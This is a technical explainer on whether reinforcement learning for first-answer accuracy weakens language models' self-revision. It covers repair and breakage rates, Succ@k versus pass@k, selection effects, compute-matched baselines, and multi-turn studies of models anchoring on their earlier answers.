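# Does training for first-answer accuracy weaken a language model's ability to revise its answers?

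## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often finish a model's training with reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a question, a checker marks the final answer right or wrong, and training makes answers marked right more likely. People then use these models in conversations and long tasks, where someone has to notice a wrong answer and the model has to produce a better one. Whether training on single answers makes models worse at correcting wrong ones is disputed, partly because "correcting" can mean several different things.

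In a school arithmetic problem, Christina is buying gift bags for a party to which she has invited 16 friends. She needs 0.75 bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs 2 dollars, so the right answer is 16 × 0.75 × 2 = 24 dollars. A model removes the absent quarter, which leaves 12 guests, then mistakenly multiplies by 0.75 and gets 9 bags, or 18 dollars. When the user writes "try again", the model repeats its steps and answers 18 dollars.

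The problem and the first mistake come from a real session with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, printed by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. In the real session, the model reached 24 dollars after the prompt told it to look for problems in its answer, though it gave a muddled account of what had been wrong. The example's stubborn ending is typical of what Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in models after reinforcement learning on single questions. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, they call such models "effective solvers but poor revisers".

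### What the model reads

A model's context is all the text it reads before its next output. From the context the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Seen this way, the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output $y$ given a context $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

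$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A conversation works the same way, with a longer context. According to Anthropic's documentation, its interface is stateless by default, so developers send the full history with every request, and the earlier "assistant" turns need not have come from its model Claude. Sample code in OpenAI's *Conversation state* adds the whole first response, including the model's encrypted reasoning, to the input for the second.

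The second answer about the gift bags continues a text that already contains a worked solution ending in 18. The model can check that solution line by line, but the solution can also pull the next answer towards 18. Anchoring on own output means that a model gives an earlier answer more weight than its evidence deserves, because the model produced it or just because it is in the context. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona described a related bias in *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Communications of the ACM). All six models that Pan's team tested favoured their own text, and the bias grew with each round of self-correction.

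### What training on single answers optimises

With an outcome reward, the training score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Liu and colleagues write the objective of single-turn training, in which each episode is one question and one answer, as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x, y)]$$

The model writes one response $y$ to a question $x$ drawn from the training set $\mathcal{D}$. The reward $R$ scores the response, and training adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average score. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or +1 and −1.

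The usual algorithms are PPO and GRPO. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), samples outputs from the current policy and uses a second learned function to estimate each output's advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. It makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also clips the ratio of new to old probability so that moving the policy far in a single update brings no extra gain in the training objective.

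Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to the same question instead of training a separate value function. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used GRPO with 16 answers per question. It also rewarded correct formatting, which this example ignores. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, no answer's reward differs from the mean, so the question contributes nothing.

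In the objective, $x$ is always a bare question. No episode contains a finished wrong answer followed by a request for another, so the reward never scores how the model responds to such a request. But that response depends on the same $\theta$, which every update changes. Any effect on revision after a finished answer is therefore a side effect, and the dispute is about its size and direction. Multi-turn training, where an episode contains several attempts or exchanges, directly scores what the model does after its first answer.

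### Three kinds of revision

Revision is producing a new answer after an earlier one is already in the context, whether or not anyone has said the earlier one was wrong. It can happen inside the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Outcome reward does reward this kind of revision. It depends only on the final answer, so a trace that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as one with no mistakes. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with outcome reward and no human-written reasoning to imitate. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its traces. In one example, the model stops partway through an equation with nested square roots, writes "Wait, wait", and starts again from the first line.

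Most such second looks change nothing. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, took 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to find every point where a trace arrived at a candidate answer. Over 90% of the steps from one candidate to the next confirmed the earlier answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The 2% figure is a share of all second looks, including those that followed a right answer and had nothing to fix, so it is a poor measure of how often a model recovers from a wrong answer.

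A model can also revise a finished answer without outside information about whether it was right. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction. One of their prompts begins "Assume that this answer could be either correct or incorrect", and the model receives it whether its answer was right or wrong. It has to find any error itself and leave a correct answer unchanged.

The remaining kind is revision after feedback or new information, such as a failed software test, a search result, or a user pointing out the faulty line. Even "try again" can be feedback. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, a right answer ends the episode and only a wrong one is followed by "try again", so the phrase indicates that the last answer was wrong. If a user types it after every answer, it carries no information, and the revision is intrinsic self-correction. Otherwise similar studies can differ on this point,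 which accounts for a good part of the early disagreement over whether models can correct themselves at all.

### The argument of 2023 and 2024

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) made the optimistic case for self-revision in *Self-Refine*. Their method has one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in the prompt. Across seven tasks, from dialogue to code, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The exception was mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's criticism of its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

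Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, without feedback. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. (They tested GPT-4 on 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight answers.) On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. Huang and colleagues attributed the gains found in some earlier studies to oracle labels, meaning that the experimenters used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. With the key, GPT-4's accuracy on the same word problems rose to 97.5%. But using the key this way prevented models from changing right answers to wrong ones, which was most of the problem when they reviewed their answers without it.

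They also criticized unclear first prompts. One *Self-Refine* task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that all of them were required. Self-correction raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues added the word "all" to the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it. The original gain had come mostly from clarifying the task during self-correction.

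In their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers with conflicting results had been answering different questions. Some had asked whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, others whether it can do so with outside help, and others whether the final answer beats those from rival methods. They found no convincing evidence of unaided success except in tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. Models could correct their answers when they had reliable external feedback or had been fine-tuned on large sets of corrections. The survey identified producing feedback as the bottleneck, because models could usually fix an error once a reliable source had pointed it out.

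Results from newer models are less negative, but they don't overturn the diagnosis. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models review their answers without feedback. On SAT problems, which involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula and whose solutions are simple to check, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, its accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%, even with an extra step for criticising its answer. It corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of all the questions in that part and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 13.25%.

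These comparisons test finished models, and none of them holds a model fixed while varying its training. GPT-3.5, for example, may have been bad at revision from the start, so a poor result is no evidence that reinforcement learning on single answers caused the weakness.

### Three claims that can come apart

"Training for first-answer accuracy weakens revision" could mean that training lowers the repair rate, the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right. It could mean that training reduces the variety of later attempts. Or it could be a loose way of saying that first answers improved and revision stayed where it was. (First-answer accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on its first complete answer, after any reasoning trace.)

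The most direct form of the claim is that training lowers a model's repair rate, the share of its errors that it corrects. Comparisons between models make this look plausible but support it only weakly. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5, with 66% accuracy on a set of word problems, repaired 26.8% of its errors unaided, while a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired 16.7%. The DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors on 500 questions, so its rate rests on about five repairs. The two models also failed on different questions. Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. If that is right, training could lower a model's repair rate by removing its easy errors, with no loss of ability on any single question. First-answer accuracy and repair rate can clearly move in opposite directions, but testing whether training weakens revision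 requires comparing the same model before and after training.

Variety is a property of the policy's whole distribution of answers, and is usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is right. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model only on its correct answers. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose, but with more than eight attempts its pass@k fell below that of the untrained model. Training had concentrated probability on a few outputs the model already favoured, which is called sharpening. Sharpening leaves a model that ignores feedback little chance of correcting a wrong answer, since its second attempt is close to another draw from the same narrow distribution. A model that uses feedback could lose variety across independent attempts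 and still change an answer after being told it was wrong. Succ@k can distinguish these two models where pass@k cannot, because it counts the problems solved within $k$ successive attempts, with the model seeing its earlier attempts each time.

The gain from revision can shrink even when a model's ability to revise is unchanged, because a model with better first answers has fewer errors to fix. Suppose a model corrects a quarter of its wrong answers and spoils no right ones, both before and after training, while its first-answer accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. The gain from revision falls from 10 points to 2.5, and an evaluator who looks only at that gain will report a decline. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern within reasoning traces. They fine-tuned two models to imitate traces that stopped at the first candidate answer, and trained other copies on traces that continued to the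 sixth. Training on the longer traces gave a final accuracy 4.05 points higher on average. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points and better correction afterwards for only 0.3, even though the extra training text consisted of reconsidering earlier answers. Because the models were trained to imitate written examples, the result doesn't settle how training with an outcome reward affects revision.

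For each of the three claims, we also need to specify the kind of revision. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training rewarded recovery from errors within the reasoning trace on every question, but never presented the model with a wrong final answer it had already given. The same training could therefore improve revision before the final answer while leaving revision after it unchanged or making it worse.

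## Measuring revision separately from first-answer accuracy

Final accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model revises. A model that gets more questions right the first time will usually also have more right after a review, even if the review changes nothing. To measure revision, an evaluator has to mark and compare each question's first and revised answers. The measures below are for revision after a finished answer, with or without feedback.

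### Four outcomes and two rates

In a two-attempt test each question ends in one of four ways, because the first answer is right or wrong and so is the second. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, gave the figures for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model is old, and the figures describe it before the researchers trained it to revise, but they make a good worked example because the review did so much damage. As percentages of all questions:

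| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 36.8 | 15.8 | 52.6 |
| Wrong at first | 4.6 | 42.8 | 47.4 |
| Total | 41.4 | 58.6 | 100 |

The net change is 4.6 − 15.8 = −11.2 points. The repair rate $r$ divides the repaired answers by all the wrong first answers, and the breakage rate $b$ divides the broken answers by all the right ones:

$$r = \frac{4.6}{47.4} \approx 9.7\%, \qquad b = \frac{15.8}{52.6} \approx 30\%$$

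So the review fixed about one wrong answer in ten and spoiled three right answers in ten. If $a$ is first-answer accuracy, the net change is

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,b$$

First-answer accuracy can therefore determine whether review raises or lowers final accuracy. If Gemini's two rates stayed the same but its first-answer accuracy were 20%, review would raise accuracy by about 1.8 points. If its first-answer accuracy were 80%, review would lower accuracy by about 22 points.

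Many researchers report repairs and breakages as shares of all questions, which hides how often a model repairs a wrong answer or breaks a right one. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) reports breakage both ways for a model reviewing its own translations into formal logic. On one benchmark, the model broke 5.7% of all items, or 7.7% of those that were initially right. The two numbers are close because most first answers were right, but they can be much further apart when few are. In the multiple-choice part of BBEH, the collection of hard reasoning tasks that Stav and colleagues used, Mistral Large broke 9.75% of all answers. Only 27.75% of its first answers had been right, so its breakage rate was 35%.

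Conditional rates can also mislead when they are combined after being measured under different conditions. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), a study of how models respond to other models' answers, defines harmful and beneficial revision rates that match breakage and repair. But it computes the harmful rate only where some or all of the peers were wrong, and the beneficial rate only where some or all were right. Each rate is sensible by itself, but combining them in the formula for net change would mix two different situations.

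### Answers that the marking software cannot read

Suppose 10 of 100 first answers hit the length limit before the model states a result, so the marking software finds no answer and counts them as wrong. In the review, the model has room to finish, and 7 of the 10 answers are correct. The table of outcomes therefore shows 7 repairs, although the model has not replaced any wrong answers with right ones.

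Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, found that this happens often enough to swamp the effect that researchers want to measure. They split the net change into three parts:

- the change on questions where the software could read both answers;
- the gain from unreadable first answers that became readable and right;
- the loss from right first answers that became unreadable.

They applied the split to 29 combinations of model and task, mostly with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Twelve had a meaningful share of unreadable answers, and there readability generally had a larger effect than the change on readable answers. Review seemed to do harm when the prompts tended to cut the revision short and to help when the prompts were repaired, but the change on readable answers was small both times.

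As a check, Chen and colleagues forced a readable final answer out of reasoning the models had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of review and its effect on readable answers. That is a strong reason to compute repair and breakage rates on the readable pairs as well as on all pairs, though the readable pairs are not a neutral sample, since revision affects which pairs are readable. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) takes a workable approach, counting missing answers as wrong but flagging each one so that anyone can separate them later.

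### Repeated review

The two rates also predict what happens when a model reviews its answer again and again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, start from the fact that an answer is right after round $t$ either because it was right before and survived, or because it was wrong and the model repaired it:

$$\text{Acc}_t = (1-b)\,\text{Acc}_{t-1} + r\,(1-\text{Acc}_{t-1})$$

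Accuracy stops moving when breakages and repairs balance. Calling that level $\text{Upp}$, we need $b\,\text{Upp} = r\,(1-\text{Upp})$, which gives

$$\text{Upp} = \frac{r}{r+b}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this level by $\alpha = 1-r-b$, so

$$\text{Acc}_t = \text{Upp} - \alpha^t(\text{Upp} - \text{Acc}_0)$$

For Gemini 1.5 Flash, $\text{Upp}$ is 0.097 / (0.097 + 0.300), or about 24%, and $\alpha$ is about 0.60. The formula gives the measured accuracy of 41.4% after one review and predicts about 35% after two and 31% after three. Yang and colleagues call $\text{Upp}$ an upper bound, which fits models that improve with review. If a model starts above $\text{Upp}$, as Gemini did, its accuracy falls toward that value.

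The limit doesn't depend on first-answer accuracy, so two models with the same repair and breakage rates approach the same final accuracy even if one starts out more accurate. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by setting the initial accuracy to different values and finding that the results converged. When an experimenter uses the answer key to stop at the first right answer, the breakage rate $b$ is zero, and the limit is 100% for any model with a repair rate above zero.

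All this assumes that the two rates stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues made that more plausible by showing the model only its latest answer, and their predicted curves fitted the results well over five rounds on eight models. But the assumption can fail even if the model doesn't change. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 20 have a 50% chance of repair in each round and the other 80 have no chance. The repair rate is 10% in the first round. In the second, the model repairs 5 of the remaining 90, or 5.6%, because only 10 of them can be repaired.

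Deterministic revision is an extreme case. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), models always chose the most probable token when revising, and 49% of first revisions reproduced the old solution exactly. Because the same input then gives the same output, later rounds can't repair or break those solutions. The 24% for Gemini is a projection from a single review, and nobody has measured it.

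### Succ@k, pass@k and distinct answers

When a checker can report failures to the model, as in programming, evaluators usually allow several attempts. Liu and colleagues measure Succ@k, the share of problems solved within $k$ successive attempts, with the model seeing its earlier attempts each time. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems on the first attempt and 12 more by the fifth, its Succ@5 is 42%.

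Succ@k doesn't measure how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one, because the episode stops at the first right answer. A model that changes its answer whenever asked, whether or not it was right, can still score very well.

For pass@k, at least one of $k$ independent attempts has to be right, and the model sees none of the others. Evaluators usually draw $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ right ones and estimate

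$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@$k$ measures what the model can reach in $k$ fresh attempts, without any revision. Luck also raises the score, so guessing at random among four options gives a pass@4 of 68%. Outside an experiment, someone still has to work out which of the $k$ answers is right.

The two measures are most useful together. If a model gets a question right in 40% of fresh attempts, its pass@5 is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. Its Succ@5 is also 92% if it ignores its earlier attempts, but 40% if it repeats its first answer every time. A model that uses the feedback on its wrong answers should do better than 92%. When Succ@k is lower than pass@k, the earlier attempts are making the model less likely to succeed.

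The share of distinct answers can help explain a shortfall. Liu and colleagues divide the number of distinct answers a model gives by its number of attempts, so five identical answers score 20% and five different ones score 100%. They found that this share fell after training on single questions. The measure does not reflect the quality of the answers. Five random numbers also score 100%, and a model that repeats a correct answer scores as low as one that repeats a wrong one. The share is therefore meaningful only for questions the model has got wrong, and only alongside a measure of success.

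### The selection problem

A repair rate is the share of its own errors that a model corrects, and two models rarely make the same errors. Suppose model A misses 50 of 100 questions and repairs 10. Model B misses only the hardest 20 of those 50 and repairs 2. A's repair rate is 20% and B's is 10%, but A's rate may be higher because its errors include easier questions, not because it is better at revising.

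But the two models can be compared only on the 20 questions that both missed. If A repaired just 1 of them, its rate there is 5% against B's 10%, so B is the better reviser on those questions. A's other 9 repairs were on questions that B had answered correctly at first. If A had instead repaired 4 of the 20, A would be better. A's overall rate is 20% and B's is 10% in both cases, so the overall rates can't show which model is better at revising.

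Training for first-answer accuracy tends to produce exactly this pair, with A as the model before training and B as the model after it.

Li compared GPT-3.5 with a more accurate DeepSeek model. When the models classified their own errors, 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's were errors of logic or misreadings of the problem. Li acknowledges that this method is shaky, since the models were classifying errors they had failed to avoid. DeepSeek also made so few errors that the 95% interval for its repair rate, 6% to 35%, contains GPT-3.5's entire interval, 20% to 34%. Li tested each model only on its wrong answers, so there is no breakage rate to compare with the repair rate.

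Comparing models on shared errors removes most of the problem, but luck still affects the results. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can miss a question that it would get right four times in five. If the evaluator asks that model to revise its answer, it will probably succeed even if it has no skill at revising. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often a fresh answer to the same question would be right. If B's fresh answers to the 20 hard questions are right 10% of the time, B would get 2 right on average by starting over, which is as many as it repaired.

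### Inserted errors, right answers and neutral prompts

Two models may make different mistakes on the same question, so one could score better at revision because its mistakes were easier to fix. An experimenter can prevent this by writing the same wrong solution into each model's conversation, in place of the model's own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, assembled about 2,000 such errors. They range from off-by-one answers on trivial questions to faulty solutions that language models had produced for real mathematics problems.

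Testing a model on inserted errors may overstate its ability to revise, because it might easily spot an error that it would never have made. Its own errors come from gaps in its knowledge. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as part of a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Kumar and colleagues trained a model on a fixed collection of corrections and tested it during training. Its correction rate rose on a fixed set of wrong answers from the original model, but fell substantially on the wrong answers it was now producing itself. A benchmark of inserted errors alone would have shown steady progress. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) scores artificial errors separately from errors drawn from a trained model's own reasoning.

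Inserting errors can also reintroduce selection. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept only tasks on which the model had already failed to correct the inserted error unprompted. This is reasonable for comparing different presentations of an error, but the resulting correction rates can't be taken as the model's usual rates.

A fair test also needs right first answers, because a model that changes every answer would look good at revising if all its first answers were wrong. Some evidence suggests that readiness to change is partly one general tendency. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct after a user pushed back, then used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. Where replies had been cut short, the classifier scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on this second task,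 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overlap is modest, but it means that a test with only wrong answers gives a model some credit for being willing to change any answer.

The request for revision can also distort the result. A request sent only after wrong answers amounts to feedback, as can the words "try again". *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) points out that such a request leaves only one possible answer to a yes-or-no question. In a multiple-choice question, it rules out one option. Sending the same request after every answer avoids this problem, but the wording can still bias the model. In the examples that Kumar and colleagues print, the instruction reads "There might be an error in the solution above". This invites changes even when it follows every answer, and it may account for some of the right answers that Gemini changed to wrong ones.

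### Fresh answers for the same compute

Revision takes extra computation, and extra computation improves accuracy even without revision. The simplest way to use it is to ask the question several times from scratch and take the most common answer, which is called majority voting or self-consistency. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) made majority voting the baseline that revision has to beat. The study drew 16 independent answers per question and calculated the accuracy of voting with 1 to 16 of them, which gives a curve of accuracy against tokens generated. Each revision method's accuracy is then compared with the accuracy of voting at the same number of tokens.

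On 150 competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with a single answer of about 540 tokens. It scored the same with Self-Refine, which repeatedly criticizes and rewrites an answer, but used about 2,630 tokens. Voting with that many tokens scored 73.0%, 6.3 points higher, so Self-Refine seems harmless only when compared with a single answer. Mirzaei ran 36 such comparisons with voting, covering seven methods and three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The methods were reliably worse than voting in ten comparisons and reliably better in none. With 150 questions, the comparisons could typically detect differences of about five or six points, so they could have missed small benefits.

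In Reflexion, a model retries only if it judges its own answer wrong. In one of his results, the smallest model judged all its answers right, so it never retried, and its "Reflexion" result was just the result of answering once. A revision score is hard to interpret without knowing the share of answers the model changed.

Voting is the right comparison when nobody knows which answers are wrong. When a test can detect failure, as with computer programs, the equivalent comparison is to retry from the original question until an attempt passes. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) made this comparison on 378 short programming tasks, with up to eight retries. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% of the tasks on the first attempt. This rose to 68.8% when the model was given its failed program and the test output before each retry, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from feedback. However,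 the model reached 74.9% when it retried without either.

Verma added a placebo condition, in which the model saw its failed program and was told only that the program was wrong. Models of every size did about as well with this as with the full test output. So in this experiment the diagnostic information helped little, and the harm to the smaller models came from rereading the failed program. At 7 billion parameters, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant.

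Other models have done better with feedback. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repair with error messages matched or beat fresh sampling for three of four models on another set of programming tasks, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. This comparison is less controlled, because repair attempts always used the most probable token while fresh attempts chose tokens partly at random. Even so, it rules out any general claim that fresh attempts are better.

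Researchers also have to decide what counts as equal compute. Mirzaei counted the tokens a model writes, which favours revision because it leaves out the tokens the model reads when reviewing its earlier work. Bilal and colleagues counted the arithmetic for every token read or written. Their method revises a solution until it stops changing, then starts a new one, and votes at the end. It matched plain voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost by up to 7.3 points on the others. However, on a sample of problems where the two methods were equally accurate, it took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 for voting.

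Measuring how training affects revision requires a separate baseline for each model. Training can change how much a model gains from fresh attempts, so revision may look better or worse by comparison only because the baseline has changed.

### Free-form and multiple-choice answers

The answer format affects both rates. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions in free-form and multiple-choice versions and had them review their answers for up to five rounds. The models often changed their free-form answers. Early changes tended to fix wrong answers, while later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. With multiple choice, the models kept their right answers but seldom changed their wrong ones.

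The four-outcome figures that Stav and colleagues published for BBEH in 2026 don't follow this pattern. Converted into rates, they are:

| Model | Free-form: repair | Free-form: breakage | Multiple-choice: repair | Multiple-choice: breakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 15% | 24% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 24% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22% | 7% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24% | 25% | 27% | 23% |
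| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9% | 0.5% | 25% | 3% |

Four of the five models changed a larger share of their right answers to wrong ones in multiple choice than in free-form questions, and three corrected a larger share of their wrong answers. Rahmani and colleagues compare the formats better, because the two parts of BBEH contain different questions. Stav and colleagues tested newer models and had each one write a criticism before revising, which may have prompted more changes. Marking could also explain part of the disagreement, because Rahmani and colleagues used simple matching for multiple choice but a language model for free-form answers, and an inconsistent marker records changes between right and wrong that never happened.

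A model can more easily repair a wrong answer by guessing when the question is multiple choice. If it drops a wrong option and picks randomly from the remaining three, it will be right a third of the time, whereas a random guess at a free-form mathematics problem will almost never be right. A 25% repair rate can therefore be mediocre on multiple-choice questions but impressive on free-form problems, and averaging the rates across formats gives a result that is hard to interpret.

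### Which controls recent tests have

These are the controls in five tests from 2026, with Tsui's benchmark for comparison:

| Test | Right first answers included | Source of errors | Same errors for every model | Request gives no hint of correctness | Fresh-sample baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Yes | Model's own | No | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Model's own | No | Yes | No |
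| Mirzaei | Yes | Model's own | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bilal and colleagues | Yes | Model's own | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verma | No | Model's own | No | No, by design | Yes |
| Tsui | No | Inserted, plus a check on own errors | Yes | Yes | No |

No test has all of them. The 2026 tests lack only shared errors. This matters little for their purposes, since most of them compare ways of using one model, but it matters a great deal for comparing a model before and after training. The tests with a fresh-sample baseline also used small models, of at most 9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how the strongest current models would perform.

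The only obstacle to a test with every control is the number of questions it needs. A repair rate of 10% measured on 30 errors has a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 points. With 300 errors, the margin falls to about 3.4 points. But a model with 94% first-answer accuracy has to answer 5,000 questions to make 300 errors, and an earlier version of the model will have made only some of the same errors.

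## Testing whether a chat model is held by its own earlier answers

When a model gives two wrong answers in a row, the first may have caused the second, or the question may have been too hard both times. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by editing the conversation, though not by reading it alone. The experimenter leaves the user's messages unchanged, replaces the model's earlier answers, and has the model write its next answer again. If the new answers are better on average, the original earlier answers were making the later ones worse.

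Write $u$ for the user's messages, $a$ for the model's earlier answers, $a'$ for the edited versions and $S(y)$ for the score of the next answer $y$. The effect of the edit is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid u, a')}[S(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid u, a)}[S(y)]$$

The experimenter can remove the earlier answers, summarise them, correct them or replace them with wrong ones. If $\Delta$ is positive after removal, the earlier answers were making the model do worse, and if it is negative, they were helping. Both terms in $\Delta$ are averages because a single rerun can come out better by chance.

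Most of the tests below measure revision after new information, because the user adds or corrects facts during the conversation. In the tests with inserted wrong answers, the user only repeats the question.

### Questions revealed piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could do from a single message and had a simulated user reveal them in pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready, then gives the other details in separate messages, with the melting last. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will get 3 hours, and must abandon that answer when it learns about the melting.

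The researchers ran 15 models on 600 tasks, ten times each, covering code, database queries, function calls, arithmetic, captions and summaries. Scores were on average 39% lower in the split conversations than when the user gave everything at once, a relative fall that would take a score of 90 to about 55. When the user gave the same pieces together as a bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording itself lowered scores only slightly.

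Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The 90th-percentile score across the ten runs of a task fell by 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. Models could often still solve a task in conversation, but they failed much more often on other runs of the same task. We would expect this if a chance early mistake determined the rest of the conversation, but also if models were just unreliable at combining scattered facts.

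Laban and colleagues favoured the first explanation, partly because of when models first gave a full answer. In code and arithmetic, conversations scored 30.9 on average if the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 if it came in the last fifth. However, the experiment didn't control when models answered, and the problems they answered early may have been harder for other reasons. Correct programs were also 27% longer when they came from split conversations than from single messages, which suggests that models were patching old attempts instead of starting again.

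One comparison comes close to an intervention on the model's earlier answers. At the end of some split conversations, the user restated all the pieces in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6% across four tasks, compared with 90.9% when it got the list with no conversation before it. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5%, compared with 84.4%. Both models had every fact in the latest message, so the preceding conversation lowered their scores by 14 to 18 points. But that conversation contained the user's fragments as well as the model's answers, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

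### Added facts and corrected facts

A model might avoid the trouble with split questions by waiting until it has all the facts. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two set-ups. In one, the user adds facts, as before. In the other, the first message contains every fact but some of the values are wrong, and the user corrects them one at a time. For example, the first message might give Jay's rate as 30 snowballs an hour, and a later one might correct it to 20. The model then has no reason to wait before answering, and has to revise its answer after each correction.

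GPT-4o rated how closely the logic and steps of each final answer resembled those of the previous answer. Most were rated very similar, and the ratings had much the same distribution whether the final answer was right or wrong. The researchers call this "contextual inertia" and conclude that models carry earlier work forward regardless of its quality.

The similarity ratings are weaker evidence than they look. Two solutions to the same word problem share most of their steps even when neither was copied from the other, and correcting one number should leave most of the steps unchanged. The study needed a baseline, such as the similarity between the final answer and a fresh answer to the full question. Its "good" histories are also those that ended in a right answer, whatever the earlier answers were like, so they include both conversations where the model kept sound work and ones where it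 threw out bad work. Mixing the two could hide a model's ability to tell good work from bad.

Xingwu Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify the cause of each failure. It attributed 70% to 90% of them to earlier answers that were either wrong or correct but misleading, and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. The researchers included only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when given all the information at once, which removes most failures due to difficulty.

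But GPT-4o only read the transcripts, and nobody tested its verdicts by editing the earlier turns. An answer given before the model has all the facts is usually wrong, so anyone looking for an earlier error will find one, whether or not it caused the last error. The 70% to 90% figure is best treated as a hypothesis about where the errors came from.

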